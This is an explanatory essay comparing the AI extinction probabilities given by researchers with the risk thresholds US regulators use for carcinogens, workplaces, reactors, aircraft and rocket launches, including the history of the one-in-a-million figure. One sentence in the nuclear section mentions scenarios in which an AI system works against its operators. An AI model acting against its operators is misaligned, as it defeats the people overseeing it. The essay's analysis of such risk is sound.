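# Regulatory Risk Thresholds and the Estimated Probability of AI Extinction

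## What the comparison sets side by side

Regulatory risk thresholds are probabilities of harm that government agencies use to decide which hazards need action. Agencies that oversee chemicals, food, nuclear plants and aircraft all use them, and the most familiar is one in a million. US regulators will often leave a chemical alone if it adds less than a one-in-a-million chance of harm over a person's lifetime. A probability below which a regulator treats a risk as too small to require action is called a *de minimis threshold*. According to *Concept of a De Minimis Risk*, a University of Delaware teaching slide, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration frequently use one in a million over a 70-year lifetime.

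Most estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will kill everyone are far larger than the risks regulators act on. They run from thousandths of a percent to well above 10%, and many AI researchers give figures of 1% or more. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey with a median answer of 10%, though the question covered extreme disempowerment of humanity as well as extinction. Because extinction would kill everyone, an estimate of its probability is also an estimate of each person's chance of dying that way. In its simplest form, the claim is that regulators act on risks of about one in a million per person, while many AI researchers put the risk from AI at one in a hundred or one in ten.

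This comparison reached a wide public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Hubinger considers the risk from present models low but worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* then drew the comparison with regulated industries, saying that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It asked readers to picture Boeing's head of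 safety announcing such odds for the next generation of aircraft.

The Boeing comparison is persuasive only if Hubinger's number and an aviation regulator's number measure the same kind of thing. Checking whether they do requires defining a few terms.

### Risk to one person, risk to a population

*Individual risk* is the probability that a hazard kills one person with a given exposure, such as someone who breathes the air at a factory fence for a lifetime. *Population risk* is the expected number of deaths, which is individual risk summed over everyone exposed. For chemicals and radiation, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Population Health Impacts* computes it as the average person's lifetime risk multiplied by the number of people.

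Suppose a hazard gives each of the 8 billion people alive a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Most people would never notice this individual risk, but the population risk is 8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000, or 8,000 expected deaths. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) does this calculation for an imagined case in which releasing a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and remarks that 8,000 is a great many deaths for a single product. He does not treat the result as decisive. The calculation multiplies a very small probability by a very large loss, and decision theorists have long argued about whether people should act on such results.

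Risk analysts usually write these probabilities as powers of ten, because the zeros get hard to count. One in a million is 10⁻⁶, where the 6 means that the 1 is in the sixth place after the decimal point. A number in front multiplies it, so 3 × 10⁻⁶ is three in a million. Raising the exponent by one, as from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, makes the probability ten times larger.

| In words | Power of ten | Percentage | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
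|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 10⁻¹ | 10% | 800 million |
| One in a hundred | 10⁻² | 1% | 80 million |
| One in a thousand | 10⁻³ | 0.1% | 8 million |
| One in ten thousand | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01% | 800,000 |
| One in a hundred thousand | 10⁻⁵ | 0.001% | 80,000 |
| One in a million | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001% | 8,000 |

The differences between these rows are hard to see in percentages. A reader may take both 0.001% and 0.0001% to mean "practically nothing", though the first is ten times the second. The same factor of ten separates 1% from 10% at the top of the table, a difference people argue about fiercely.

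### Lifetime and annual risk

A probability of death means little without a time period. *Lifetime risk* covers about 70 years, and *annual risk* covers one. EPA's *AirToxScreen Glossary of Terms*, which covers toxic air pollution, defines a lifetime cancer risk of 1-in-1 million to mean that if a million people breathe a certain level of a pollutant continuously for 70 years, one of them may develop cancer because of it.

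That definition covers cancer cases, and not every cancer is fatal, so a one-in-a-million cancer risk is a smaller risk of death. It also covers only cancers beyond those from other sources. Risk analysts call this added risk from a hazard the *incremental risk*. About 400,000 people in every million get cancer at some point in their lives, according to figures that the state regulator Oregon DEQ takes from the American Cancer Society. A pollutant right at the threshold would raise that number to 400,001.

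Confusing annual risk with lifetime risk produces errors of a factor of 70. The older glossary in EPA's *NATA* warns readers not to compare the two without first multiplying the annual figure by 70. An annual risk of one in a million is therefore about 70 in a million over a lifetime, or one in 14,000. Dividing a lifetime risk of one in a million by 70 gives about one in 70 million per year. Two regulators can both say "one in a million" and mean very different levels of protection. Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, and some estimates of AI extinction specify no period.

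### Why an extinction probability is also a personal one

Häggström begins his essay by asking the reader to imagine sitting in the back of a taxi with two family members. A drawbridge starts to rise, and the driver offers to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. If the reader agrees, each person's chance of dying is the full 1%, however many others are on board, because one crash kills them all. A passenger can therefore refuse for their own sake, without counting the other lives.

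The same reasoning holds with 8 billion people. If AI has a 10% chance of killing all humans within ten years, then a person who would otherwise have lived through those ten years has a 10% chance of dying that way. Someone who is old or very ill faces a somewhat lower risk because they may die of something else first. The extinction probability also leaves out AI disasters that would kill many people but not everyone, which add to each person's risk. A healthy adult is unlikely to die of something else over a short period, so the extinction probability is roughly a minimum for that person's risk of death from AI.

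The comparison works only for estimates of literal extinction. Much of the public argument is about *p(doom)*, an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that some people use the term to mean the death of all humans, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. A researcher who says 20% and means loss of control is not estimating that you have a 20% chance of being killed.

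Häggström thinks the personal reading is also the better argument. Writers on extinction often stress the future generations who would never be born, which makes the expected loss vastly larger. He now considers this a detour, because AI may threaten "you and me and all our loved ones" by 2030.

A pollutant at the regulatory threshold is a very different danger from extinction, even when the individual risk is the same. It kills a few people among many, and usually nobody can tell which ones. CDC's *Cancer* gives an example with a larger risk. About 500 of every 1,000 men get cancer in their lifetime, an added risk of one in 1,000 would make it 501, and nobody could tell which of the 501 got cancer from the chemical. If 8 billion people each ran an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, the toll would almost certainly be within a few hundred of 8,000. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction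 has the same expected toll of 8,000, but the actual toll would most likely be zero and otherwise 8 billion.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) compares two invented cases. In one, a giant roulette wheel spins above 40 million Californians and its ball kills exactly one of them. In the other, each Californian has a separate gun overhead with a one-in-40-million chance of firing. Every Californian runs the same risk in both cases, but with the guns there is a 63% chance that at least one person dies and a 26% chance that at least two do. If all the guns were instead wired to a single trigger with a one-in-40-million chance of going off, each person's risk would be the same and the expected number of deaths would still be one, but either nobody would die or all 40 million people would. Extinction risk is like the single trigger. Anyone who thinks this third arrangement is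 worse than the other two needs a reason other than individual risk or population risk.

### Contractualism, complaints and prospects

A threshold for individual risk limits the risk to any one person, regardless of how many others share the danger. One school of moral philosophy also starts from what each person has to bear, so the comparison raises a moral question as well as an arithmetical one.

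*Contractualism* here means the theory T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one that some individual could reasonably reject. The test is whether you can justify what you do to each person it affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* includes an example close to the work of regulators. City officials find hazardous waste near people's homes. Digging it up will release enough chemicals to damage the lungs of anyone who comes close, but leaving it there would be much more dangerous, and evacuating the city is not feasible. If the officials warn everybody to stay indoors, no resident can reasonably reject a principle that lets them dig up the waste, because every alternative leaves somebody worse off.

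A *complaint* is an individual's personal reason for rejecting a principle, and its strength depends on how badly the principle affects that individual. Contractualists compare complaints one at a time and do not add them together. In Scanlon's example, a worker named Jones is suffering agonising electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. Rescuing him means cutting the broadcast for fifteen minutes and annoying millions of viewers. A utilitarian adds up everyone's gains and losses, so enough annoyed viewers might outweigh Jones. A contractualist would cut the broadcast, because no single viewer has a complaint anywhere near as strong as his. By the same logic, nobody in the earlier example can object to the total of 8,000 expected deaths, because each of the 8 billion people can object only to their own one-in-a-million chance of dying.

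Under *ex ante contractualism*, a risk of death can ground a complaint, and the strength of that complaint depends on the person's prospects before the outcome is known. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, Bob lives in a big city, benefits all his life from his own and other people's driving, and then dies when a blameless driver hits him. If complaints are judged by how things turned out (*ex post*), Bob has a very strong complaint against allowing cars, and since nearly every useful activity eventually kills someone, contractualists would have to forbid nearly everything. On the *ex ante* view, Bob faced a very small risk and could expect large benefits, so he could not reasonably reject a principle that permits driving. Steuwer notes that a one-in-40-million risk of death is comparable to the risks people accept when they cross a road or cook with gas, and so makes for a rather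 trivial complaint. Scanlon favoured the *ex post* view in 1998, but he and most other contractualists have since moved to the *ex ante* view or to some mixture of the two. The matter is still in dispute.

On the *ex ante* view, a person has a very small complaint against a one-in-a-million risk of death and a serious one against a 10% risk. The strength of the complaint does not depend on whether the other 8 billion people would die as well, which some readers will find strange in the case of extinction.

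### Two separate questions

One reason to compare these numbers is to see how large the gap is. Dividing an AI extinction probability by a regulatory threshold in the same units gives the *ratio to the threshold*. On the crudest reading, 10% against one in a million, the ratio is 100,000. Even a thousandth of a percent, near the low end of published estimates, would be ten times the threshold. But the 10% is a researcher's personal judgement of the risk of death over ten years, while the one in a million is a risk of cancer over seventy years that toxicologists derive from measured doses. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, among the best-known holders of a 10% estimate, has said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The economist Harford (2026) quotes him with approval in *The problem with P(doom)*. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform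 policy* goes further and argues that these numbers, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast people meet, do not come from a validated model or method.

The other question is whether the threshold has any moral authority. If regulators chose one in a million mainly because it was a convenient round number, then a risk 100,000 times higher would show that governments treat AI differently from pesticides, but showing that anyone is being wronged would take a further argument. If the number instead reflects something like the *ex ante* contractualist idea of a complaint too small to count, then a person facing a 10% risk can object that developers are imposing a risk on them that nobody may impose without a very good justification.

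A person can be confident about the present risk but undecided about what level would be acceptable. Häggström judges the present risk to be well into double-digit percentages and is sure that this is far too high. He declines to name an acceptable level, saying only that it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk.

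## Choosing a threshold: one in a million for carcinogens

Anyone who compares AI with regulated hazards has to pick a threshold, and the familiar choice is one in a million. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced that number in the 1970s for traces of drugs in meat. Other regulators later adopted it for polluted air, waste sites and pesticides, but they use it in different ways.

### How a ban turned into a number

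In 1958, the US Congress adopted the *Delaney Clause*, named after the New York congressman James Delaney. Under it, no food additive can count as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, recounts that the Eisenhower administration at first saw no need for the clause. A health department official wrote that singling out one class of diseases would be anomalous, but that the department would not object if mentioning cancer would calm people's fears. In 1960, Congress extended the clause to colourings.

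The ban applied no matter how small the risk was. For most poisons, toxicologists assumed that doses below some level did no harm. They set a safe dose by dividing the highest dose that did no visible harm to animals by a safety factor, typically 100. According to the National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels*, Congress wrote the clause on the presumption that nobody could identify a safe dose of a carcinogen, a substance that causes cancer, in this way. The theory behind that presumption became stronger in the 1970s. Crump (2018) recalls in *Cancer Risk Assessment and the Biostatistical Revolution of the 1970s* that scientists came to realise a cancer could start with a mutation in a single cell. If one damaged cell is enough, halving the dose may halve the risk, but no dose above zero removes it.

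The difficulty came with diethylstilbestrol (DES), a carcinogenic drug that farmers gave to cattle to make them grow faster. In 1962 Congress made an exception to the ban, allowing farmers to give animals a carcinogenic drug as long as an FDA-approved test found "no residue" of it in the meat. The 1962 date comes from *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (2019) by Rodricks, who worked on the problem as an FDA scientist. *A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks Permitted by Health, Safety and Environmental Policy* (Sadowitz and Graham, 1995) dates the exception to 1968, the year of a separate set of animal-drug amendments.

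Chemists can show that meat contains less of a residue than their method can detect, but not that it contains none. Cooper (1985), who was the FDA's chief counsel from 1977 to 1979, points this out in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*. By the early 1980s chemists could measure many substances at around one part per billion, so a drug that left "no residue" by an old method might leave one by a new method. If the FDA had insisted on proof of total absence, no drug could have qualified for the exception.

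FDA officials decided to work out the smallest residue that mattered and require a test sensitive enough to detect it. Toxicologists would feed the drug to animals at high doses and count the tumours. Statisticians would use the results to estimate the cancer risk at doses far too low for experiments to measure it directly. Officials would then choose a lifetime risk small enough to ignore and find the corresponding dose.

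The FDA needed a number for that last step and took one from a paper on how to design animal tests. Kelly (1991), in *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk*, traces the number to Thanksgiving 1959, when the health secretary advised people not to buy cranberries because some contained small amounts of a carcinogenic weedkiller. The panic nearly ruined the growers. The health department then asked the National Cancer Institute how to tell which carcinogens were safe and at what levels. Two of the institute's scientists, Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan, published the paper in response in 1961. They had to define "safe" to discuss a test of safety, so for the sake of discussion they assumed a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100 million. Mantel later said they "just pulled it out of a hat."

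The FDA proposed one in 100 million in 1973 and moved to one in a million in 1977. Rodricks credits the new figure to the agency's general counsel, Peter Barton Hutt, who arrived at it after long discussions with Rodricks and others. The new figure allowed a hundred times more estimated risk, but the FDA also adopted a more cautious formula, which offset some of the change. Statisticians had found that the earlier formula, Mantel and Bryan's curve, could understate the risk at low doses. Hutt's proposal used a straight line instead, so that a dose ten times smaller always carried a tenth of the risk. If a certain dose gives cancer to one animal in ten, a straight line puts the one-in-a-million dose at a hundred-thousandth of that dose.

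Kelly treats the 1977 rule as final, but Cooper, who ran the FDA's legal work for part of that period, wrote in 1985 that the agency had never finalized its proposal and had issued another revision that October. The proposal stalled partly because drug makers would have had to supply data and detection methods that looked highly impractical for most products. By then it had already had its main effect, which was to get FDA officials used to deciding cases by estimating a risk and comparing it with one in a million.

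### What Kelly found when she asked for the reasons

In 1991, Kathryn Kelly of Delta Toxicology set out to find the documented basis for the one-in-a-million threshold. She searched the toxicological, medical and government databases back to their beginnings, usually in the mid-1970s, and found nothing. She then telephoned the White House, the EPA, the FDA, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Greenpeace and two former heads of the EPA, among others.

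No official at any agency that used the number could tell her where it came from, though several guessed. One thought it was the chance of being hit by lightning, another thought it was an economic criterion, and a third assumed that people liked the sound of the phrase. One federal official told her, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions."

Kelly's main complaint is that later regulators misread the number. The FDA had meant one in a million as "essentially zero", a level below which nobody needed to look further, and had stated that it was not an acceptable level of residue in meat. Other agencies then adopted it as the most risk they would allow. Kelly compares this to a car whose speed nobody can measure below one mile per hour. A regulator might reasonably treat that speed as standing still, but it would be an odd speed limit for a motorway. Few people had debated the figure,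 and the FDA commissioner received only two responses to a request for public comments on it.

Kelly's telephone survey is good evidence that the people who applied the number did not know its history, but weaker evidence for her conclusion that it was "completely arbitrary". In Rodricks's account, lawyers and scientists chose it deliberately, together with a formula they had reasons to prefer. Neither Kelly nor Rodricks gives a reason for choosing one in a million over one in 100,000 or one in ten million. Kelly was also arguing for less expensive clean-ups of waste sites, and she overstates how narrowly regulators applied the figure. She writes that they used it almost exclusively for waste sites, pesticides and a few carcinogens, and not for air, but Congress had written one in a million into the Clean Air Act in 1990.

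### What each regulator does with its number

Regulators use thresholds in several ways. In one procedure described in Adler's *Why De Minimis?* (2007), the regulator permits any risk below the threshold and bans the rest. In another, the regulator ignores risks below the threshold and gives those above it a fuller review, which may consider costs. Regulators also use thresholds as targets for how far a polluter must reduce a risk. The table lists the main US cancer rules as Adler (2007) and Sadowitz and Graham (1995) described them. All the risks are incremental, over a lifetime or a working lifetime.

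| Regulator and hazard | Whose risk | Number | What the number does | Does cost count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, food additives outside the Delaney Clause | Consumer at the 90th percentile | One in a million | Settles the matter | No |
| EPA, air pollutants, first step | Most exposed person | 1 in 10,000 | Sets a ceiling | No |
| EPA, air pollutants, second step | As many people as possible | One in a million | Sets a target | Yes |
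| EPA, air pollutants, 1990 law | Most exposed person | One in a million | Starts a review | Only in the review |
| EPA, abandoned waste sites | Person with "reasonable maximum exposure" | One in a million to 1 in 10,000 | Starts the inquiry at the low end, sets a ceiling at the high end | Between the two |
| OSHA, workplace chemicals | Worker exposed for a whole working life | 1 in 1,000 | Decides whether OSHA may act | In deciding how far to go |

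For food, the FDA applies its threshold to a consumer at the 90th percentile, who takes in more of the substance than nine people in ten. It cannot weigh an additive's benefits. Cooper's example is acrylonitrile, a chemical that leached in tiny amounts from a new plastic soda bottle. The FDA moved to ban the bottles in 1977 and could not consider that glass bottles injure more people. Two years later, an appeals court ruled that the agency had more latitude than it thought and could disregard amounts that clearly presented no danger to health.

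FDA lawyers used that latitude to narrow the Delaney Clause case by case. In 1980 the agency approved lead acetate in hair dye. Lead causes cancer in animals, but each application added only half a microgram to the bloodstream, which already contained at least 35 micrograms, and the estimated cancer risk was well below one in a million. In 1982 the agency announced that it would allow carcinogenic impurities in an additive if the additive as a whole did not cause cancer. It then tried to extend the argument to colourings that were themselves carcinogenic, but a court ruled in 1987 that Congress had meant zero risk from colour additives. A 1992 ruling, *Les v. Reilly*, rejected a one-in-a-million allowance for pesticides in processed food.

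Regulators treat contaminants more leniently than additives. According to the National Academies, the FDA accepted an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000 from PCBs (a family of industrial chemicals) in fish. Officials considered how widespread the chemicals were and the benefits of eating fish.

**Pesticides.** Congress resolved the pesticide dispute with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, but accounts differ on whether the Act contains a number. The editors' summary of Turner's article describes a new safety standard that allows a cancer risk of no more than one in a million. In the article itself, Turner says the figure is in "report language", the explanation that a congressional committee publishes alongside a bill, where it clarifies the Act's phrase "reasonable certainty of no harm". He later writes as though the limit were part of the law. His first, more specific account is more plausible,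 because the FDA had long used the same phrase as its general test of food safety, and a Clinton administration proposal that Sadowitz and Graham describe in 1995 had nearly the same wording and no number. If the figure is only in the report language, the EPA could move away from one in a million without asking Congress to amend the Act.

Turner shows that the 1996 law left the Delaney Clause in force for food additives, colourings and animal drugs, and only took pesticide residues out of the definition of a food additive. Several newspapers wrongly reported that the law had repealed the clause.

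The two-step rule for air pollutants came out of a 1987 case about vinyl chloride, a raw material for plastic. According to *Determining an Acceptable Level of Risk* (Travis and Hattemer-Frey, 1988), Judge Robert Bork wrote that the EPA must first decide what level of emissions is safe, without considering cost or technical feasibility. It could consider them only afterwards, when deciding how much extra protection to add as a margin of safety.

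The EPA responded that it would ordinarily accept a lifetime cancer risk of at most 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, and that the margin of safety should then bring as many people as possible down to one in a million. The first number is close to a *tolerability limit*, a probability above which a regulator normally refuses to allow a risk, whatever its benefits. The EPA has always refused to make it absolute. In its 1988 proposals on benzene, a carcinogenic solvent, it was prepared to accept a risk of about 1 in 1,000 for the most exposed people near leaking equipment, reasoning that the leaks would cause only about 0.3 cancers a year nationwide.

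In 1989 members of Congress proposed a numerical legal limit for factory emissions. Rosenthal, Gray and Graham (1992), in *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*, explain that the final Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 used a number only to determine when the EPA must consider further regulation. Factories must first install the best pollution controls available. The EPA then has to consider a stricter standard only if the remaining risk to the most exposed person is above one in a million. A factory well over that level may still comply with the law.

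Superfund, the EPA's programme for abandoned waste sites, accepts cancer risks from one in a million to 1 in 10,000 for someone with a "reasonable maximum exposure". No clean-up is necessary below that range, and a 1991 EPA directive told site managers not to clean up a site within it without adequate justification. Kelly notes that the EPA's 1990 rules treat one in a million as a "point of departure" for choosing a clean-up level, and allow risks above 1 in 10,000 in some circumstances. An EPA lawyer who helped to draft the rules explained that a single strict number would be expected to leave the agency with fewer remedies that were protective enough to compare.

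For waste facilities that are still operating, the EPA proposed that a risk above one in a million would oblige the operator to study clean-up options, but the chosen option would only need to reduce the risk to between 1 in 10,000 and one in a million. A 1993 New Jersey law went further and required state officials to set clean-up standards at an added risk of one in a million. Kelly objects most to this use of the number as a target.

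Regulators can also use the same figure to protect very different numbers of people. Sadowitz and Graham point out that the FDA used one in a million to protect about 200 million people who ate meat, while several EPA offices used it to protect one hypothetical person with the highest possible exposure. If all 200 million meat-eaters were at the threshold, about 200 would get cancer from the drug, whereas the expected number of cancers would be close to zero if one person at a factory fence were at the threshold and everyone else were well below it.

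**Workplaces.** The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses a threshold a thousand times higher. In 1977 it proposed to cut carcinogens in workplaces to the lowest level that was technologically and economically feasible. Industry challenged its benzene standard, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck it down because OSHA had not shown that benzene posed a significant risk at the levels in question. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a reasonable person might consider a risk of 1 in 1,000 significant but could not consider one in a billion significant. He left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between those two figures, which differ by a factor of a million. According to *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, the ruling also pushed other agencies towards numerical estimates, because they now had good reason to measure a risk first if they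 wanted their rules to survive in court.

OSHA does not regulate a workplace carcinogen if the risk over a working life is substantially below 1 in 1,000. Unions have complained that Justice Stevens gave 1 in 1,000 as an example of a risk that was plainly large enough to regulate, and that OSHA treats it as a minimum. They wanted the agency to be free to act on risks as small as one in a million.

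When a risk is above 1 in 1,000, OSHA reduces it only as far as industry can manage, so the remaining risk can be large. The National Academies list several such risks for standards that OSHA revised in the 1980s. A worker exposed to the legal maximum of benzene had a lifetime cancer risk of between 5 and 16 in 1,000. For acrylonitrile, the chemical from the soda bottles, the risk was 39 in 1,000. Finkel, in *No War on Occupational Cancer*, criticizes a later standard that left more than 4 workers in 100 with cancer.

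Regulators defend the looser threshold partly by comparing it with the risk of ordinary accidents at work. In 1984, the average risk of a work-related death over 45 years was 2.9 in 1,000 at private companies with more than ten employees, and between 7.6 and 18.6 in 1,000 in mining and other high-hazard jobs. Regulators also presume that workers accept higher risks in return for their pay. That argument is hard to apply to someone who lives near a factory, and harder still to apply to AI extinction, since most of the people at risk don't work in the AI industry.

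### What regulators did in 132 cases

To study agencies' actual decisions rather than their official thresholds, Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987), in *Cancer risk management*, collected 132 federal decisions on carcinogens in which an agency had estimated the risk before deciding whether to regulate. They used notices in the *Federal Register*, where the government publishes its rules, and the supporting documents. For each decision, they recorded up to three figures: the individual risk to the most exposed person, the number of people exposed, and the population risk in cancer deaths per year.

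They took the agencies' estimates at face value because they wanted to know how officials had reacted to those figures. The estimates were upper limits. For example, the FDA's estimate for the sweetener saccharin was 1,200 deaths a year, and the agency said the true number was somewhere between zero and 1,200.

Agencies had acted on every chemical with an individual risk above 4 in 1,000. At the other end there was a level below which they almost never acted. Both levels depended on the population risk:

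| Population risk | Agencies always acted above | Agencies never acted below |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large, with the whole US population exposed | 3 in 10,000 | One in a million |

Travis and colleagues call the upper level *de manifestis*, a risk obvious to any ordinary person. Agencies regulated risks above this level regardless of cost. Between the two levels, among 23 chemicals with cost figures, agencies regulated when it cost less than $2 million to save a life and did not when it cost more. Travis and colleagues warn that the data behind this finding are limited.

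In 58 cases the researchers knew both the individual risk and the number of people exposed, which ranged from 9,700 to 230 million. Agencies' decisions to regulate depended on the expected number of deaths and had no strong relation to the size of the exposed population. Agencies left many minute risks to very large populations unregulated where hardly any deaths were expected. They were also willing to leave quite high individual risks unregulated if few people were exposed. For example, the EPA declined to regulate radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants even though the most exposed people had a risk of about 1 in 1,000. It conceded that if individual risk had been the only criterion, a risk that high "might well have led to a decision to regulate", but it gave more weight to the very small number of expected deaths and to factors such as cost.

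The lines that Travis and colleagues drew mostly reflect decisions made under the Reagan administration, since only six of the decisions they used came before 1980. All the cases in which agencies declined to act on risks below the lower line date from after 1983. They write that before 1980, people generally agreed that a risk of one in a million could be ignored, however many people were exposed. They also had few cases that combined a small population with a high risk, so they added 19 workplace decisions, assuming that the public should have at least as much protection as workers.

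Travis and colleagues were surprised by how consistent the agencies were. Eight years later, Sadowitz and Graham looked at the official numbers and concluded the opposite. They found risk levels in US regulation ranging from 1 in 100, the EPA's recommended level for action on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, to 1 in 100 million. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Travis and colleagues found agreement only at the extremes. For a hazard that reaches the whole country, the level above which agencies always acted was 300 times the level below which they never did, leaving a lot of room for disagreement in between.

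The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, attributes differences between agencies' cancer decisions mostly to the different laws they administer. Sadowitz and Graham reply that most of those laws contain only general phrases, which left officials wide freedom to choose a number, and that strong personalities and bureaucratic politics influenced the choice at least as much as Congress did.

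Regulation often left cancer risks well above one in a million. Travis and Hattemer-Frey took 36 carcinogens that agencies had already regulated and calculated the risk to someone exposed to the legal maximum for 70 years. About 70% still carried an upper-limit risk above one in a million, and about 30% above 1 in 10,000. They concluded that it was economically unrealistic to treat every risk above one in a million as unacceptable.

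The closest match to AI is the case in which the whole US population is exposed, because an extinction risk falls on everyone. If we set the units aside for now, a 1% estimate is about 33 times the level above which agencies acted regardless of cost. An estimate of 0.001% falls in the range where agencies considered the cost per life saved before deciding whether to act.

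## Choosing a threshold: limits for nuclear, aviation and other accidents

A chemical at the one-in-a-million threshold kills a few people scattered through a large population. An AI catastrophe of the kind Hubinger fears would either kill everyone at once or not happen at all. Regulators of reactors, aircraft, rockets and dams work with hazards more like this, such as a dam that kills nobody in most years but may kill a whole town in the year it fails.

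These regulators also have to estimate the probability of accidents that have rarely or never happened. Toxicologists can count tumours in rats, but engineers can't run large numbers of reactors until they fail to see how many melt down. They instead estimate how often each pump, valve and operator will fail and combine the results, a method called *probabilistic risk assessment*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, had no such method until 1975, according to its 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

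Extinction differs from a nuclear accident because nobody would be left to tighten the rules afterward. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, by contrast, prompted the NRC to start writing numerical safety goals.

### Failures, accidents and deaths

Accident regulators set limits on how often a part or system fails, how often an accident happens, and how likely a given person is to die. For an airliner, engineers estimate the probability of a particular fault, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. They add up the probabilities of the faults that could bring the aircraft down to estimate how often crashes will happen. A passenger's risk of death depends on that frequency and on how many hours they fly.

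| Rule | Number | What it measures | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airliners, catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion | Failure of a system | Flight hour |
| US reactors, core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Accident | Reactor-year |
| US reactors, large early release | 1 in 100,000 | Accident | Reactor-year |
| US reactors, prompt death | 1 in 2 million | Risk to a person nearby | Year |
| UK, limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | Risk to a person | Year |
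| UK, "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million | Risk to a person | Year |
| US rocket launches, individual limit | 1 in a million | Risk of death or serious injury to a person | Launch |
| US rocket launches, collective limit | 1 in 10,000 | Expected deaths and serious injuries among the public | Launch |

The aviation figure is the easiest to misread because it applies separately to each failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes it from 1988 guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains the reasoning in its guidance to manufacturers. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no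 worse, which allowed one system-caused accident per ten million hours. They then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each one a hundredth of the allowance, or one per billion flight hours.

If someone flies 20 hours a year on an aircraft that only just meets all 100 allowances, and nobody survives a crash, their risk of dying from a system failure is 20 × 10⁻⁷, or two in a million a year. Mistaking one in a billion for the passenger's own hourly risk would give a figure a hundred times too low. Pilot error and bad weather add further risk.

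The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches, for which it limits the risk to people directly. No member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of death or serious injury from a launch, which protects people who live next to the launch site. The expected number of such casualties among the public as a whole may not exceed one in 10,000 per launch. (People in aircraft and people working at neighbouring sites come under separate limits.) This collective limit protects the much larger number of people under the flight path. If a million people are at risk, their average risk can be no higher than one in ten billion. Unlike many of the figures in the table, the launch limits are legally binding.

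### The US nuclear safety goals

In 1986 the NRC adopted two qualitative safety goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual. Their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks. That comparison requires another way to get the same benefit, and it is hard to say what that would be for advanced AI.

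The NRC measures progress towards these goals with two numbers. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of dying from cancer caused by the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying from cancer with other causes. Adler converts the prompt-death figure to 1 in 2 million a year, which implies that about 5 in 10,000 people die in ordinary accidents each year. The figure for cancer, which the NRC has accepted for new types of reactor, is 2 in a million a year. Because both goals are percentages of other risks, they loosen if those risks rise.

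Neither number is a tolerability limit. The NRC reasoned that 0.1% was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern about it, and added that a larger risk would not necessarily be significant. Its advisory committee understood the staff to see the safety goal as "a sort of aspirational objective". In 1990 the commissioners noted that a sample of plants did better than the health objectives, but refused to make the numbers a condition of a licence because the estimates were too uncertain. The NRC's caution applies even more to estimates by AI forecasters, who have no component failure rates or fleet of operating plants to work from.

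The NRC also left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of the goals because it saw no basis for measuring those risks. These are the reactor hazards that most resemble those in many accounts of how AI could kill everyone, in which people misuse a system on purpose or a system works against its operators.

Goals about deaths are hard to apply to a reactor design, so the NRC also uses benchmarks for the steps that lead to a death. The core should suffer serious damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. If it does, the containment building around the reactor should fail no more than one time in ten. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000 a year, the NRC's benchmark for a large release of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate. The health objective of 1 in 2 million is 20 times smaller, so the release benchmark is consistent with it if such a release would kill an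 average person within a mile about one time in 20. Quoting the core-damage benchmark as the risk of death that the NRC accepts for a plant's neighbours overstates that risk by a factor of 200.

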